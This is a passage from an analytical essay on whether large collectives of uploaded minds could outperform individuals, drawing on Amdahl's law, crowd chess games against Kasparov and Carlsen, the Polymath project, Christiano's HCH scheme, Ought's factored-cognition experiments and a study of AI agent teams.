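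These experiments measure delays of fractions of a second on trivial tasks. A mathematician surely needs much longer to get back into a proof after an interruption, but the experiments do not measure how long. A faithful upload would have the same limits, since an emulation has to reproduce the brain's internal processes, including its bottlenecks. Faster hardware would shorten each interruption in real time, but the upload would still lose the same fraction of its working time. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware could give a digital mind something like a larger working memory, so that it could follow more trains of thought at once. However, an upload would need changes to the design of its brain to use that hardware, and nobody knows how to make them.

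A society can multitask without any such changes. If everybody now alive had an upload and one percent of the eight billion uploads worked on a single problem, that problem would have 80 million workers, about the population of Germany. The other 7.92 billion could do whatever they liked. A major problem would go unattended only if the uploads' interests were very scattered.

An upload could also copy itself. A hydrologist designing a flood barrier could send one copy to study soil mechanics, another to study public finance and a third to talk to the residents. But the copies would need training. Hanson points out in his Extropy essay that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, so speeding up an upload's brain would do little to shorten its training while most of those colleagues still run at ordinary speed. He also expects merging copies to become possible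 only after the age of uploads, when people understand the organisation of the brain much better. Until then, the hydrologist could read the copies' reports but would not gain their expertise.

So the multitasking reply works for the society only if somebody pays or persuades eighty million people to work on gravity. A market alone may not do this, for the reason Olson gave. Existing societies already handle this problem, imperfectly, with taxes, universities and prizes. It would be easier to solve in Hall's box, because the owner could fund one project and nothing else. Scattering therefore looks like a problem of funding and organisation, and gives no reason to think a society of uploads is incapable of focus.

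### How much a billion workers help

Once a society has assigned its workers, the next question is how much sooner they would finish than one person. Sotala brings in Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering. Let p be the share of a job that workers can divide among themselves, and N the number of workers. The remaining share, 1 − p, is serial work. The speed-up S is then

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

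If 95 percent of a job can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it about 7 times as fast as one, a hundred about 17 times, a thousand 19.6 times, and a billion just under 20 times. As the number of workers N grows, the term p/N approaches zero but the serial 5 percent remains, so the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 20 here. Hall's thousand brains would get 98 percent of the maximum speed-up, and the other 999,999,000 would add almost nothing.

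The maximum speedup depends heavily on p, the share of the work that can be divided among workers, and nobody has measured p for scientific research. The maximum is 100-fold if p is 99 percent, but only twofold if p is 50 percent.

Running the uploads faster shortens the serial steps as well. If every member runs 100 times faster, the speed-up on the same job rises from 20 to about 2,000, so Hall's instruction to turn up the clock matters far more than his choice of a thousand brains. In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles distinguishes throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time one item takes to pass through. Posting somebody a disk full of data has high throughput but terrible latency, and large companies are much the same. A system cannot react faster than its slowest component, so a company cannot have better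 than human latency, but uploads could if they ran faster than humans.

The figure of 2,000 assumes that all the serial work is thinking. Genewein and colleagues note that even digital researchers at superhuman speed have to wait for experiments. Suppose that a fifth of the serial work, or one percent of the whole job, consists of waiting for cell cultures to grow. For a billion workers at 100 times human speed, the calculation becomes

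S ≈ 1 / (0.01 + 0.04/100) ≈ 96

If 1% of a task's original duration is waiting that can't be sped up, a 2,000-fold speed-up falls to less than 100-fold. A society of uploads could therefore do mathematics very quickly but still be rather slow at medicine, where researchers have to wait for the results of experiments.

Sotala also reports an answer to Amdahl from the computer scientist John Gustafson. In practice, people with more processors take on bigger problems, and the part they can share out grows while the serial part stays about the same. Suppose a thousand workers each spend a year on a project, with 5 percent of the year going on serial steps. Together they complete about 950 times as much as one person could in that year. The project still takes a year, but they could test 950 drugs in that time instead of one.

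This applies the multitasking reply within a single project. It suits any problem that consists of searching through many possibilities, but it helps little with a proof in which every step depends on the one before.

The history of research does not show which kind of problem is more common. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by Bloom and others that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A serial limit would produce an increase like that, but so would problems getting harder as the easy ones run out, which is the explanation Bloom and colleagues favour.

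### The cost of talking

Amdahl's law leaves out communication between workers. A group of n members has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 499,500 for a thousand members and about 5 × 10¹⁷ for a billion.

Few of those pairs need to talk, but a large group has too many pairs to work like a small one. If every member of Hall's box spent one minute a year with every other member, it would take each of them about 17 hours, or two working days. In a group of slightly more than half a million, these meetings would fill every minute of the year. Running everybody faster does not help, because each member would still need the same number of subjective minutes.

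Large groups avoid this with hierarchies. If every manager has ten subordinates, a billion workers need nine levels of management, and a message between two workers may have to travel up nine levels and down nine. Each manager shortens the message and perhaps misunderstands it. Genewein and colleagues attribute deep human hierarchies to how slowly people exchange information, and they suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk, fairly literally, to every employee. An upload could not do this as easily, because it listens and reads as a human does. It could run a hundred times faster than its staff and hold a hundred times as many conversations. It could also send a copy of itself to each employee, but the copies would then have to tell each other what they had learned.

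Speed also makes communication harder, as Hanson noticed in 1994, because delays feel longer to a fast upload. A signal through optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to reach the other side of the world. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as about 100 seconds, and would wait more than three minutes for a reply. Fast uploads would therefore have a strong reason to crowd into a few cities. Hall's box solves the problem by keeping all the uploads in one place, but most of the world's laboratories and all of its biological people would be outside.

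Larger groups do not always do better, even without such distances. *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, AI Impacts' survey of older experiments, found that groups mostly beat individuals. But in one 1952 experiment, groups of four did no better than pairs at twenty questions.

Talking is worthwhile when the other person knows something useful, which favours a society of different people over a crowd of copies. According to Genewein and colleagues, the collective intelligence of human organisations depends mainly on parallel work, which gets around the limits of a single person, and on the diversity that comes from specialisation, which brings gains that uniform groups cannot achieve. Today's collectives of AI agents gain largely from parallel work, since their specialists are often one general model with different instructions, and it is unclear how far such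 uniform groups can go. A society of different people would start with this diversity, and would keep it unless the economy replaced them all with copies of a few dozen winners.

Specialists can also shorten the serial part of a job. Einstein was stuck on general relativity partly because he lacked the mathematics of curved spaces, until his friend Marcel Grossmann, a geometer, pointed him to it. A hundred more Einsteins would have lacked it too, and each might have spent years reinventing it. AI Impacts notes that teaching somebody how to do a task often takes less effort than leaving them to work it out alone. In Amdahl's formula, a colleague with the right knowledge raises p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel. For a large group, this speeds up the work far more than raising N, the number of workers.

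### Quarrels that waste work and quarrels that cause delay

A society of uploads would have many reasons for conflict. Hanson expects some families of copies to be very loyal while others fight constantly. Uploads might control their faces more consciously than we do, which would make lies harder to spot. A thief who stole one copy could make millions more and torture them into working, without leaving physical evidence. Uploads might therefore be somewhat paranoid. Many would also be poor and in debt, and each new copy would compete with the others for wages.

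Hanson nevertheless doubts that they would turn to violence if the rest of society let them in. He observes that most societies contain groups that could seize power by coordinating, such as short people. Short people do not revolt against tall people, because another group, such as blond people, might be next, and because some of their close friends are tall. War and rebellion are more common between groups that live apart, so he advises against banishing uploads to space or taxing them especially heavily.

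Peaceful rivalry can still slow a huge society of uploads, but it does more harm by delaying steps that everyone has to wait for than by wasting labour. Suppose that 80 million uploads work on the job with a 5 percent serial part, and that intrigue and duplicated work waste nine tenths of their labour. The remaining effort, equal to that of eight million workers, still gives a speed-up of almost exactly 20. Now suppose that no labour is wasted, but each serial step has to wait for a committee, so the serial part takes twice as long. The speed-up falls to 10. A huge society can therefore tolerate feuds between research groups, and having two rival teams work on the same question may even help, because only the faster one has to succeed.

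Hall's example supports this, since science has grown even though scientists have fought over money and credit for 500 years. But the growth of science as a whole does not show that a particular problem will get the attention it deserves. If an interest group takes control of the budget, a society of uploads may focus very effectively on the wrong problem.

Politics can also distort members' beliefs. Sotala mentions groupthink, and Genewein and colleagues worry about cascades of persuasion in networks of AI agents, where one convinced member convinces the next. But AI Impacts describes a 1932 experiment in which groups solved puzzles much more often than individuals did. On the puzzles that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who had proposed them. A society of different people has many such critics,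 as long as they can speak up safely. The economist Bryan Caplan argued that competition in Hanson's economy would favour copies of the most docile, robot-like people. Hanson disputed this, but if Caplan is right, the ems would quarrel less and also correct each other less.

### Problems too big for one mind

None of these replies helps much with a problem that no member can understand as a whole, because dividing the work requires someone who understands the problem well enough to divide it.

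Miles illustrates the difficulty with the example of a rocket company. It hires specialists in engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics, who together know far more than any single engineer. This makes the company's intelligence broader than a person's, but no higher. For tasks that can't be split up, such as finding a strategy, the company can ask everyone for an idea and keep the best, but this has sharply diminishing returns. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and everyone thinks independently, the best of a thousand ideas is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a billion is about 6.1, so a million times as many people less than doubles the advantage. Real people share many assumptions, so the true gain is smaller.

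Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. Miles recalls a game from the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to an expert commentator, but it largely won the game. A committee of strong human players would probably have rejected that move if a member had suggested it. Arbital makes the more general point that prediction markets can pool people's forecasts of events that will soon be checked, but nobody has a comparable method for pooling their strategic judgement.

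Uploads might overcome this problem in three ways. One is to join minds directly, so that members exchange thoughts instead of sentences. Sotala considers this possible for digital minds. It might well work, but the result would be one large mind of a new kind, and nobody could be sure it would want what its members had wanted.

A second reply appeals to the brain. Hall notes that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, believed that our minds already work much like a society. No single part of a mathematician's brain understands a proof, yet the mathematician does, so a society might understand what none of its members can. The comparison shows that understanding can be spread over many parts, but not that conversation links people well enough to achieve this. The parts of a brain exchange signals through trillions of connections many times a second, while two people talking exchange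 only a few words in that time.

The third is the most convincing, and it needs no new technology beyond speed. Better concepts can make a problem simple enough for one person to grasp. In 1600 nobody could have grasped the motion of the planets and the tides as a single problem. Newton and his successors, who had ordinary brains, found concepts that made this possible, and each left behind notation, textbooks and worked examples that saved the next one years of effort. A good student can now learn a theory of both in a few months. A society running at 100 times human speed could do three centuries of this work in three years, except where it had to wait for experiments. Many problems that appear to need a bigger brain may only need more generations of people to simplify them.

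Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a human, would together amount to a superintelligence. That is reasonable for problems that people can divide or simplify. But some problems stay too big for a human mind however long people work on them, because no set of concepts simplifies them enough. Nobody knows how many important problems are like this, and on them a billion uploads might do no better than the best one among them.

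## Crowds against chess champions and an open mathematical problem

Nobody can test a society of uploads yet, but organisers have several times asked thousands of people to think about one problem together. Two were chess games in which a crowd voted on every move against the world's best player. In another, a group worked out a mathematical proof in the comments of a blog. All three are relevant to the complaints that large groups scatter their efforts, cannot hold a hard problem in mind and lose time to politics.

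### Kasparov versus the World

In June 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, began a game against anybody with an internet connection. Microsoft ran the event. Kasparov played White, and the World Team chose Black's moves by plurality vote, so Black played the most popular move even if most people had voted for something else. The game lasted four months, and more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Nielsen's *Kasparov versus the World* cites Microsoft's figure of more than 5,000 voters on a typical move. At that rate the average participant voted on about six of Black's 61 moves.

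Many of the voters were weak players. On one move, 2.4 percent of the votes went to illegal moves. But plurality voting tolerates weak voters well. A commenter on Nielsen's essay pointed out that a chess position has roughly 30 possible moves. If half the voters choose at random, they give each move less than 2 percent of the vote. If the other half split evenly between two good moves, each of those gets 25 percent and one of them wins.

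Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and people could vote for one of these or for a move of their own. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, estimate that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. The rest gathered on an online forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

Most of the experts ignored the forum. The exception was Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach who had recently become US women's champion. She built a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. Forum members could check whether somebody had already refuted an idea, and voters could see the reasons for her recommendation. Stronger players began to send her their analysis, including the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, who won a world championship while the game was in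 progress.

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how an idea got from one person to the voters. While looking at positions on a pocket chess set, Krush found a queen move for Black's tenth turn that was new to chess theory. She checked it with her trainers, introduced it on the forum and emailed another coach, Elisabeth Pähtz, to say she was going to propose it. It won the vote, and Kasparov later called it "a great move, an important contribution to chess". From then until move 50, the World played Krush's recommendation every time. Some votes were extremely close. On move 26 the other three coaches all backed a different move, and hers won by 42.61 percent to 42.14.

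### How the World lost

After 50 moves each side had a queen and very few other pieces, and perfect play would have led to a draw. On move 51 Krush and the forum wanted to put Black's king in the corner, but a pawn advance narrowly won the vote. Some people boasted that they had stuffed the ballot box. Microsoft replied that this was impossible, but a team member, Martin Sims, then showed that he could cast 5 percent of the votes on a move by himself. On move 52 the forum lost another close vote, to a king move that two of the other coaches preferred.

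On move 58 the email between Microsoft and Krush failed. She learned of Kasparov's move late, and her reply arrived when no staff were available to post it. The World chose a queen move that the forum's analysts knew would lose quickly. Forum members then voted to give away their queen in protest. According to an account on Slashdot, the protest move got 66.27 percent of the vote before Microsoft removed it, alleging ballot stuffing. The World resigned after Kasparov's 62nd move.

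The game was already theoretically lost before the email failure that many members blamed. Marko and Haworth trace the loss to move 54, when the World advanced a pawn that Kasparov could simply take. A queen move would probably have drawn, and complete computer tables of such endings have since confirmed this. Krush and the forum had recommended the pawn advance, so the decisive mistake came from the World's best-organised analysts. However, a forced win from that position could take another 83 moves, and Kasparov did not find it when he analysed the game afterwards. The email failure may therefore have deprived the World of a real chance that he would make a mistake.

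Kasparov told Reuters during the game that it was the greatest in the history of chess, and he later said that he had put more energy into it than into any other. He had helped to create the event, so he had reason to praise it. How hard he found the game is better evidence of the World's strength, because he had advisers and chess programs of his own, and he read the World's forum throughout, so he often knew what his opponents were planning.

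### Carlsen versus the World

The website Chess.com staged a similar game in 2025 against Magnus Carlsen, the world number one. Each side had 24 hours for a move, and five coaches advised the World. The game began on 4 April and ended in a draw about six and a half weeks later, when the World repeated the same position for the third time. TarjeiJS reports more than 143,000 players, 508,000 votes and 30,000 forum comments in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*. That is only about three and a half votes per player in a game of 32 moves. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win by a wide margin, according to the Daily Pioneer's *Magnus forced into draw in showdown against ‘the world’*.

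Carlsen thought the World played "very, very sound chess", if not very adventurously, and never gave him a chance after the opening. Yet the World had almost lost on move five. Thirty-five percent of the voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece for nothing, and the move that was played got only 700 more votes. Random mistakes scatter across many moves and do little damage, but a tempting mistake attracts a large block of votes. Dane Mattson, one of the coaches, said the discussion later became more organised and members began to identify in advance the moves that might lose the game.

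Unlike the 1999 game, the Carlsen game was Freestyle chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, so neither side could rely on known openings. Computers had changed even more since 1999, when both sides openly used chess programs and World Team members shared one called Crafty and tables of solved endings. Those programs gave poor advice in the final queen ending, but by 2025 a program on an ordinary phone could beat any human. The rule on computer help therefore mattered far more in 2025, and TarjeiJS's report does not give it. A few members could have steered the whole discussion by quietly passing on a program's suggestions. The vote on move five suggests that most people were not consulting one, because any program would have rejected the bishop move at once. Even so, the draw with Carlsen is weaker evidence about human collaboration than the loss to Kasparov.

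### The Polymath project

On 27 January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible. He knew that large groups could divide up a big project, such as a search for prime numbers on thousands of computers. He was asking about a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks", as Nielsen quotes him in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* The question about uploads is similar, since a society of them could easily handle the problems that do split up.

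Gowers chose the density Hales-Jewett theorem, which concerns tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. Each square of a three-by-three board can be labelled with two digits, from 11 to 33, for its row and column. In n dimensions each label has n digits, and there are 3ⁿ squares. Three different squares form a line if they can be ordered so that, in each position, their digits are either all the same or 1, 2 and 3 in that order. So 11, 12 and 13 form a line, and so do 11, 22 and 33. The theorem says that for any fraction of the board, say one percent, if n is large enough, nobody can mark that fraction of the squares without completing a line. The same holds for boards with more than three squares to a side.

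Mathematicians had known since 1991 that the theorem was true, but the proof used advanced methods from ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of changing systems. Gowers wanted a more elementary, combinatorial proof, or an explanation of why that approach was unlikely to work. He started with a special case. Barany (2010), in *[B]ut this is blog maths and we’re free to make up conventions*, describes rules that asked participants to post small ideas as they had them, and not to post anything they had to go away and calculate on paper. They treated this as guidance and sometimes ignored it.

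Gowers announced success in less than six weeks. By then, participants had written more than 1,000 mathematical comments, according to a count by Nielsen that Udell quotes in *Polymath = user innovation*. Writing the paper took until October, partly because the argument was scattered over hundreds of comments. The group published under the name D.H.J. Polymath.

The project shows that a group can make fast progress on research that nobody has divided up beforehand. But Gowers picked a problem he thought suitable, and everyone knew the theorem was true. Later Polymath projects had mixed results. *CrowdMath* (2026) describes a Polymath-inspired programme that MIT's PRIMES and a partner launched in 2016. Its organisers also look for approachable unsolved problems. Aniket Kittur, who studied the first project, told Inverse's *Dream Teams* that it had been "a bit of a perfect storm" and that such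 collaborations had therefore not become common.

### How much a small core did

A small number of people did much of the thinking in at least two of these efforts. Scientific American's *Problem Solved, LOL* calls the first Polymath project a bit of a disappointment in one respect, because it came down to six people, all professional mathematicians. In the Kasparov game, 10 to 20 analysts and one coach did most of the work that voters relied on.

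Another commenter on Nielsen's essay, a chess player called Steven, therefore denied that the game said much about mass collaboration. He estimated that Kasparov's rating was only 300 to 400 points above Krush's and about 150 above Khalifman's. The standard formula converts a rating gap D into the share of points that the stronger player should score:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In ordinary games, a player rated 350 points above the opponent is expected to score 88 percent, and one rated 150 points above is expected to score 70 percent. With a day or more for each move, the weaker player can consult books and try out variations on a board, which reduces the champion's advantage. Steven would have bet on three good grandmasters working together to beat Kasparov under these conditions. On this view, the other 50,000 people contributed little except their willingness to follow good advice.

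Nielsen replied that Krush had useful help from many people and that her recommendations were good because she knew what everyone had found. Some of the most important suggestions came from outside the official team, including an idea for move 15 from the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman. But Speelman was another expert, so this is better evidence for the strength of a network of strong players than for the strength of a crowd.

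The evidence from Polymath suggests that minor contributors matter more. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small percentage of users wrote most of the content, but that almost every user contributed something highly influential. A person who makes one comment may supply the missing idea, and nobody can tell beforehand who that will be. A large group therefore helps in finding both the right six people and the right stray remarks.

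A few people seem to do a larger share of the work when a problem is harder. Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the Polymath projects, which worked on research problems, with spin-offs that tackled questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad in *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*. Both used the same online format and shared dozens of participants, but a few people accounted for substantially more of the activity on the research problems. This may simply be because fewer people had the necessary training. Outsiders also struggle to see which ideas matter. In the same study, graduate students in applied mathematics were no better at picking out the comments that participants had marked as highlights than a program that mostly counted words and other surface features.

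None of these projects had a control group. Nobody played the same game against Kasparov with only Krush, Khalifman and a dozen analysts, so we can't tell how much the crowd added. Uploads could settle this by restarting a team from its saved state and giving it the same problem with and without a crowd.

### Why voting move by move can break a plan

A chess plan often takes several moves, and half of one plan followed by half of another may be worse than either. Suppose that Black can draw by advancing a pawn or by sheltering the king, that each plan needs five moves, and that any mixture loses. Every voter favours one of the plans and would carry it through if left alone. But different people vote each day and the coaches' arguments change, so the pawn plan wins any given vote with a probability of 0.7. If the votes are independent, the chance that the World completes either plan is

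0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17

The World therefore loses 83 percent of the time, although every one of its voters knew how to draw. (Majorities can also contradict one another when the same people vote every time, as in the example of the three diseases.)

Something like this happened in the queen ending. The World pushed its pawn on move 51 and moved its king up on move 52 to support it. On move 53 the king went to the corner, where the forum had wanted it two moves earlier. On move 54 the World gave up the pawn it had spent two moves helping, because the forum hoped this would free the queen to give check.

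Voters can avoid the problem if they recognise which plan the team has started and agree to finish it. That is hard for someone who drops in for six moves out of 61 and sees only four competing recommendations. A forum member tried to help with *World Team Game Strategy From Move 51 On*, which explained the ending in 30 steps so that any player could follow it. For most of the game, voters avoided the problem much more simply by following Krush, whose analysis tree preserved the plan from one day to the next. One voter recalled that by move 18 he rarely looked at anybody else's suggestions. Because voters relied on Krush so heavily, her mistakes became the World's mistakes, as on move 54.

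The Polymath project did not need a vote, because participants could pursue several approaches at once and a failed approach did not harm the others. Ideas did not have to be popular, because anyone with the training could check an argument and build on it. Gowers and other leading participants wrote summaries to keep track of the project, and a wiki stored the background material. Gowers and Nielsen compare the blogs and wiki to a shared short-term working memory in their *Nature* article, which Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reproduces in part. A proof needs only one approach to succeed, but a single bad move can lose a chess game. A collective of uploads would therefore do better to explore many plans in parallel, and to appoint someone to carry out the chosen plan where its steps are irreversible.

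### From volunteers to uploads

In six games against chess champions, including the two described here, crowds drew twice and never won. The former champion Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd in 1996. Paul, in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world’s top chess player*, adds that Viswanathan Anand beat around 70,000 players in 2024, and that Carlsen drew with a crowd in 2002, when he was 11, and beat one in 2014.

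Volunteers give very little time. If 50,000 uploads ran at 100 times human speed, a 24-hour deadline would give each one 100 days to study a move. Every member could read the entire analysis tree and vote on every move, which would remove most of the turnover that disrupts plans. The extra time would not make a weak player as strong as Khalifman, since it helps talented players most.

Everyone on the World Team was also supposed to want the same result, a win or draw for Black, but the team still had trouble with sabotage, protest votes and personal insults. Computers can now establish which moves in the final ending were mistakes. The Polymath participants all wanted a proof and could tell when they had one. A society of uploads deciding how to spend its budget would have no such common goal and no comparable way to check afterwards which faction had been right.

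## Splitting one hard problem among many short-lived workers

Most of the people who voted on the World's moves against Kasparov took part for only a few moves, and the World's plans suffered for it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a collective in which every member takes part only briefly by design. He first posted the scheme, called HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), in January 2016. Each member is a simulated person who gets a single question, spends perhaps an hour on it, gives an answer and stops.

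### A person who consults copies of himself

The definition, which Pace, in *Humans Consulting HCH*, reproduces, starts with a man called Hugh and a machine that answers questions. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he had the machine to help him. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. If Hugh(q, M) stands for Hugh's answer to the question q when he has a machine M to consult, then

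HCH(q) = Hugh(q, HCH)

HCH appears on both sides. When Christiano reposted the idea as *Humans Consulting HCH* in 2018, a commenter called cousin_it objected that many different systems may satisfy such a definition, some of them weird. An answer so persuasive that everybody who reads it passes it on unchanged, for example, would be consistent at every level. A limit on depth removes the ambiguity:

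HCH₀(q) = Hugh's answer without any machine

HCHₙ(q) = Hugh(q, HCHₙ₋₁)

The people at the bottom work alone, and the people above them rely on their answers. A persuasive bad answer can still reach the people above, but only if someone writes one.

If the question is whether a city should build a tram line, the first Hugh might ask how many people would ride it, what it would cost and what else the money could buy. The Hugh who gets the question about riders might ask how many houses stand within ten minutes' walk of the route. Somebody further down would count houses on a map without knowing that the count was for a tram line.

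Even a shallow tree gets large. With ten sub-questions per person and six levels below the first person, the number of consultations is

1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,111

Ninety percent of these people are on the bottom level. If everyone gets an hour, together they do about 127 years of round-the-clock thinking. When people can ask all ten sub-questions at once, the answer arrives after seven hours, one for each level. The work takes the full 127 years if each sub-question depends on the answer to the one before, or about 15 months at 100 times human speed.

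Christiano calls HCH the best precise definition he knows of for "a human's enlightened judgment", though he adds that it has plenty of problems. Developers could approximate it without uploading Hugh. HCH is discussed in connection with iterated amplification, a proposed way of training AI. Developers train a model to imitate a person who can consult copies of the model's previous version, then repeat the process with the new model. Short shifts suit this method because developers can record thousands of people working for ten minutes, but not for ten years. Christiano notes that the result can be no more capable than the program that makes the predictions, and he suspects that plain imitation would produce something less capable than that program.

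Uploads would allow a more literal version, in which the operator starts a fresh copy of Hugh for every question. The short shifts would limit drift, as restarts do in the Em Collective. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on learning an upload from a person's behaviour, argues that a long-running upload would have to keep studying the original person just to keep understanding her goals. The essay also discusses Yudkowsky's warning that predicting what a person will do is harder than simulating the person. A program that learns to imitate people well may therefore have to be smarter than they are, and it might not keep imitating them faithfully in new situations. The essay treats this as a fairly ordinary engineering problem. A faithful upload would avoid it, because the upload works out Hugh's answer the way Hugh does.

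Every worker in the tree is Hugh, with one question to answer and an hour to live, so there is little disagreement to aggregate. It is less certain that the tree's answers still reflect his judgement. Christiano thinks that the more guarded Hugh is, the less the system can do, but the more likely it is to serve his interests.

### Can hard thinking be cut into short pieces?

HCH can solve hard problems only if people can split hard thinking into short pieces and combine the results. This idea is called factored cognition. Ought (2018), a non-profit that set out to test it, described the pieces as small and "mostly context-free", so that people who don't know the big picture can handle them. Ordinary teamwork rarely meets that standard. For example, an engineer who designs a car's brakes spends years working on brakes and knows they are for a car.

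One objection is that some insights come only to people who have worked on a problem for months. A mathematician develops a feel for which statements are likely to be true, but can write down only part of it. When a worker stops after an hour, whatever he hasn't written down is lost. A copy also can't learn in an hour a subject that Hugh doesn't know, such as algebraic topology.

Defenders of HCH answer that long thinking already consists of short pieces. Somebody who works on a problem for a hundred years can't keep all that thought in her head, so each morning she picks up a few conclusions, takes them a little further and leaves notes for the next day. She is nearly always working on a sub-problem that her earlier self set, and a series of Hughs could do the same. This seems right about the conclusions, but it leaves out what practice does to the person. A chess player who has studied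 ten thousand positions often sees a good move at a glance, and reading her notes on those positions would not let a beginner see it. The dispute depends on how much expertise can be passed on in notes and how much comes only from practice, which nobody has measured. The operator could avoid part of the problem by uploading an experienced topologist, but she would have no practice in topology that hasn't been developed yet.

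Errors are a second worry. If each worker makes a mistake with probability e, independently of the others, and a single mistake spoils the result, then the chance that a tree of N workers gets the right answer is

(1 − e)ᴺ

If 1,111,111 workers each err once in a million consultations, the whole tree succeeds only 33 percent of the time. If workers err once in a thousand consultations but five of them vote on every question, the majority is wrong about once in a hundred million questions, and the tree succeeds about 99 percent of the time. However, copies share blind spots, so the five Hughs will often make the same mistake. But many real mistakes do no harm, and a person with ten answers in front of him may notice that one of them doesn't fit.

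The remaining objection is that nobody in the tree understands the whole problem. The Hugh who counted houses along the tram route may have seen that half were boarded up but not reported it, because he was only asked how many there were. The first Hugh will then approve the tram without knowing that many of the people it was meant to serve have moved away. He could ask other workers to look for such gaps, and an inspector could trace any conclusion back to the evidence because every message is in plain language. Companies manage without any employee who understands everything they do, but their employees usually know what business the company is in and would mention the boarded-up houses.

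### The relay and the argument trees

Ought tested parts of this on human volunteers. From September to November 2018, it ran a programming relay on Project Euler, a collection of math puzzles solved by writing short programs. One simple puzzle is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes with the shared notes and code, then handed over to someone who had seen none of the earlier work.

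The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent an average of 72 minutes per problem, so they should have solved many more than four if relay work had been as productive as solo work. However, they spread their time unevenly, and only 25 problems had chains of more than five people.

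In the longest chain, forty-one people worked one after another for a total of nearly seven hours to finish one program, and a mistake in a single line was still there at the end. One participant later recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes just to read. He made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which he could do without understanding the full problem.

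Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. It had not made a rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice. The relay was also a poor model of HCH, because each player took over the whole problem, whereas a worker in HCH gets a small part of it and can pass smaller parts to other workers.

Ought's next experiments used trees, but the group soon found that any interesting task needed an enormous one. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that Ought therefore switched in March 2019 to dividing up the evaluation of answers, on the theory that checking is often easier than solving. A judge had to choose between two answers to a question about, say, an album review, but could read no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to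 six questions, each of which went to a new judge with the same limits. These trees also grew too big. After more than two months, 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments among 22 people, one still hadn't reached an answer. Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and that players rarely came up with good general strategies by themselves.

The last experiment in the series, by Ought (2020), was smaller and easier to score. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about each that was clearly true or clearly false, and built an argument for it from sub-claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Judges then rated single steps of the argument without seeing the others, and a claim was accepted only if every step passed. There were 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Accuracy was 55 percent for bare claims, 65 percent with one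 layer of evidence and 69 percent with two, compared with 51 percent for calling every claim false.

Ought chose the cut-offs for these figures after seeing the data, and other reasonable cut-offs reduced the two-layer accuracy to 59 or 55 percent. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle. One of its examples closely resembles the boarded-up houses. Quotations about "rich kids" and "slumming brats" supported the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, and anyone who read the whole review could tell, since one of the characters had finished college. But the clues were scattered through the text, and no short quotation could correct the impression.

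These are small, early experiments, and four solved problems out of forty are little evidence of what a tree of a million practised workers could do. Ought later moved from volunteers to language models. It released the Interactive Composition Explorer, a tool for splitting a question among many calls to a model, and used it on reports of medical trials. Calls to a model are cheap and take seconds, so running a large tree no longer takes two months of volunteers' spare time.

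### Teams of AI agents

Researchers now study the same question with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, call tools and react to what happens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team design. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct communication between agents. All agents had the same tools and instructions. Each team had about the same total budget as the single agent, so each member had a smaller share.

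| Task set | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Weakest team reported, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

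On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents, but results varied enormously between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could read the regulatory news, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and the coordinator combined their findings. In Minecraft, crafting a stone wall takes three steps: look up the recipe, place six blocks and craft. One team had one agent look up the recipe and a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third did anything necessary. On tasks like this, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did at least 39 percent worse than a single agent.

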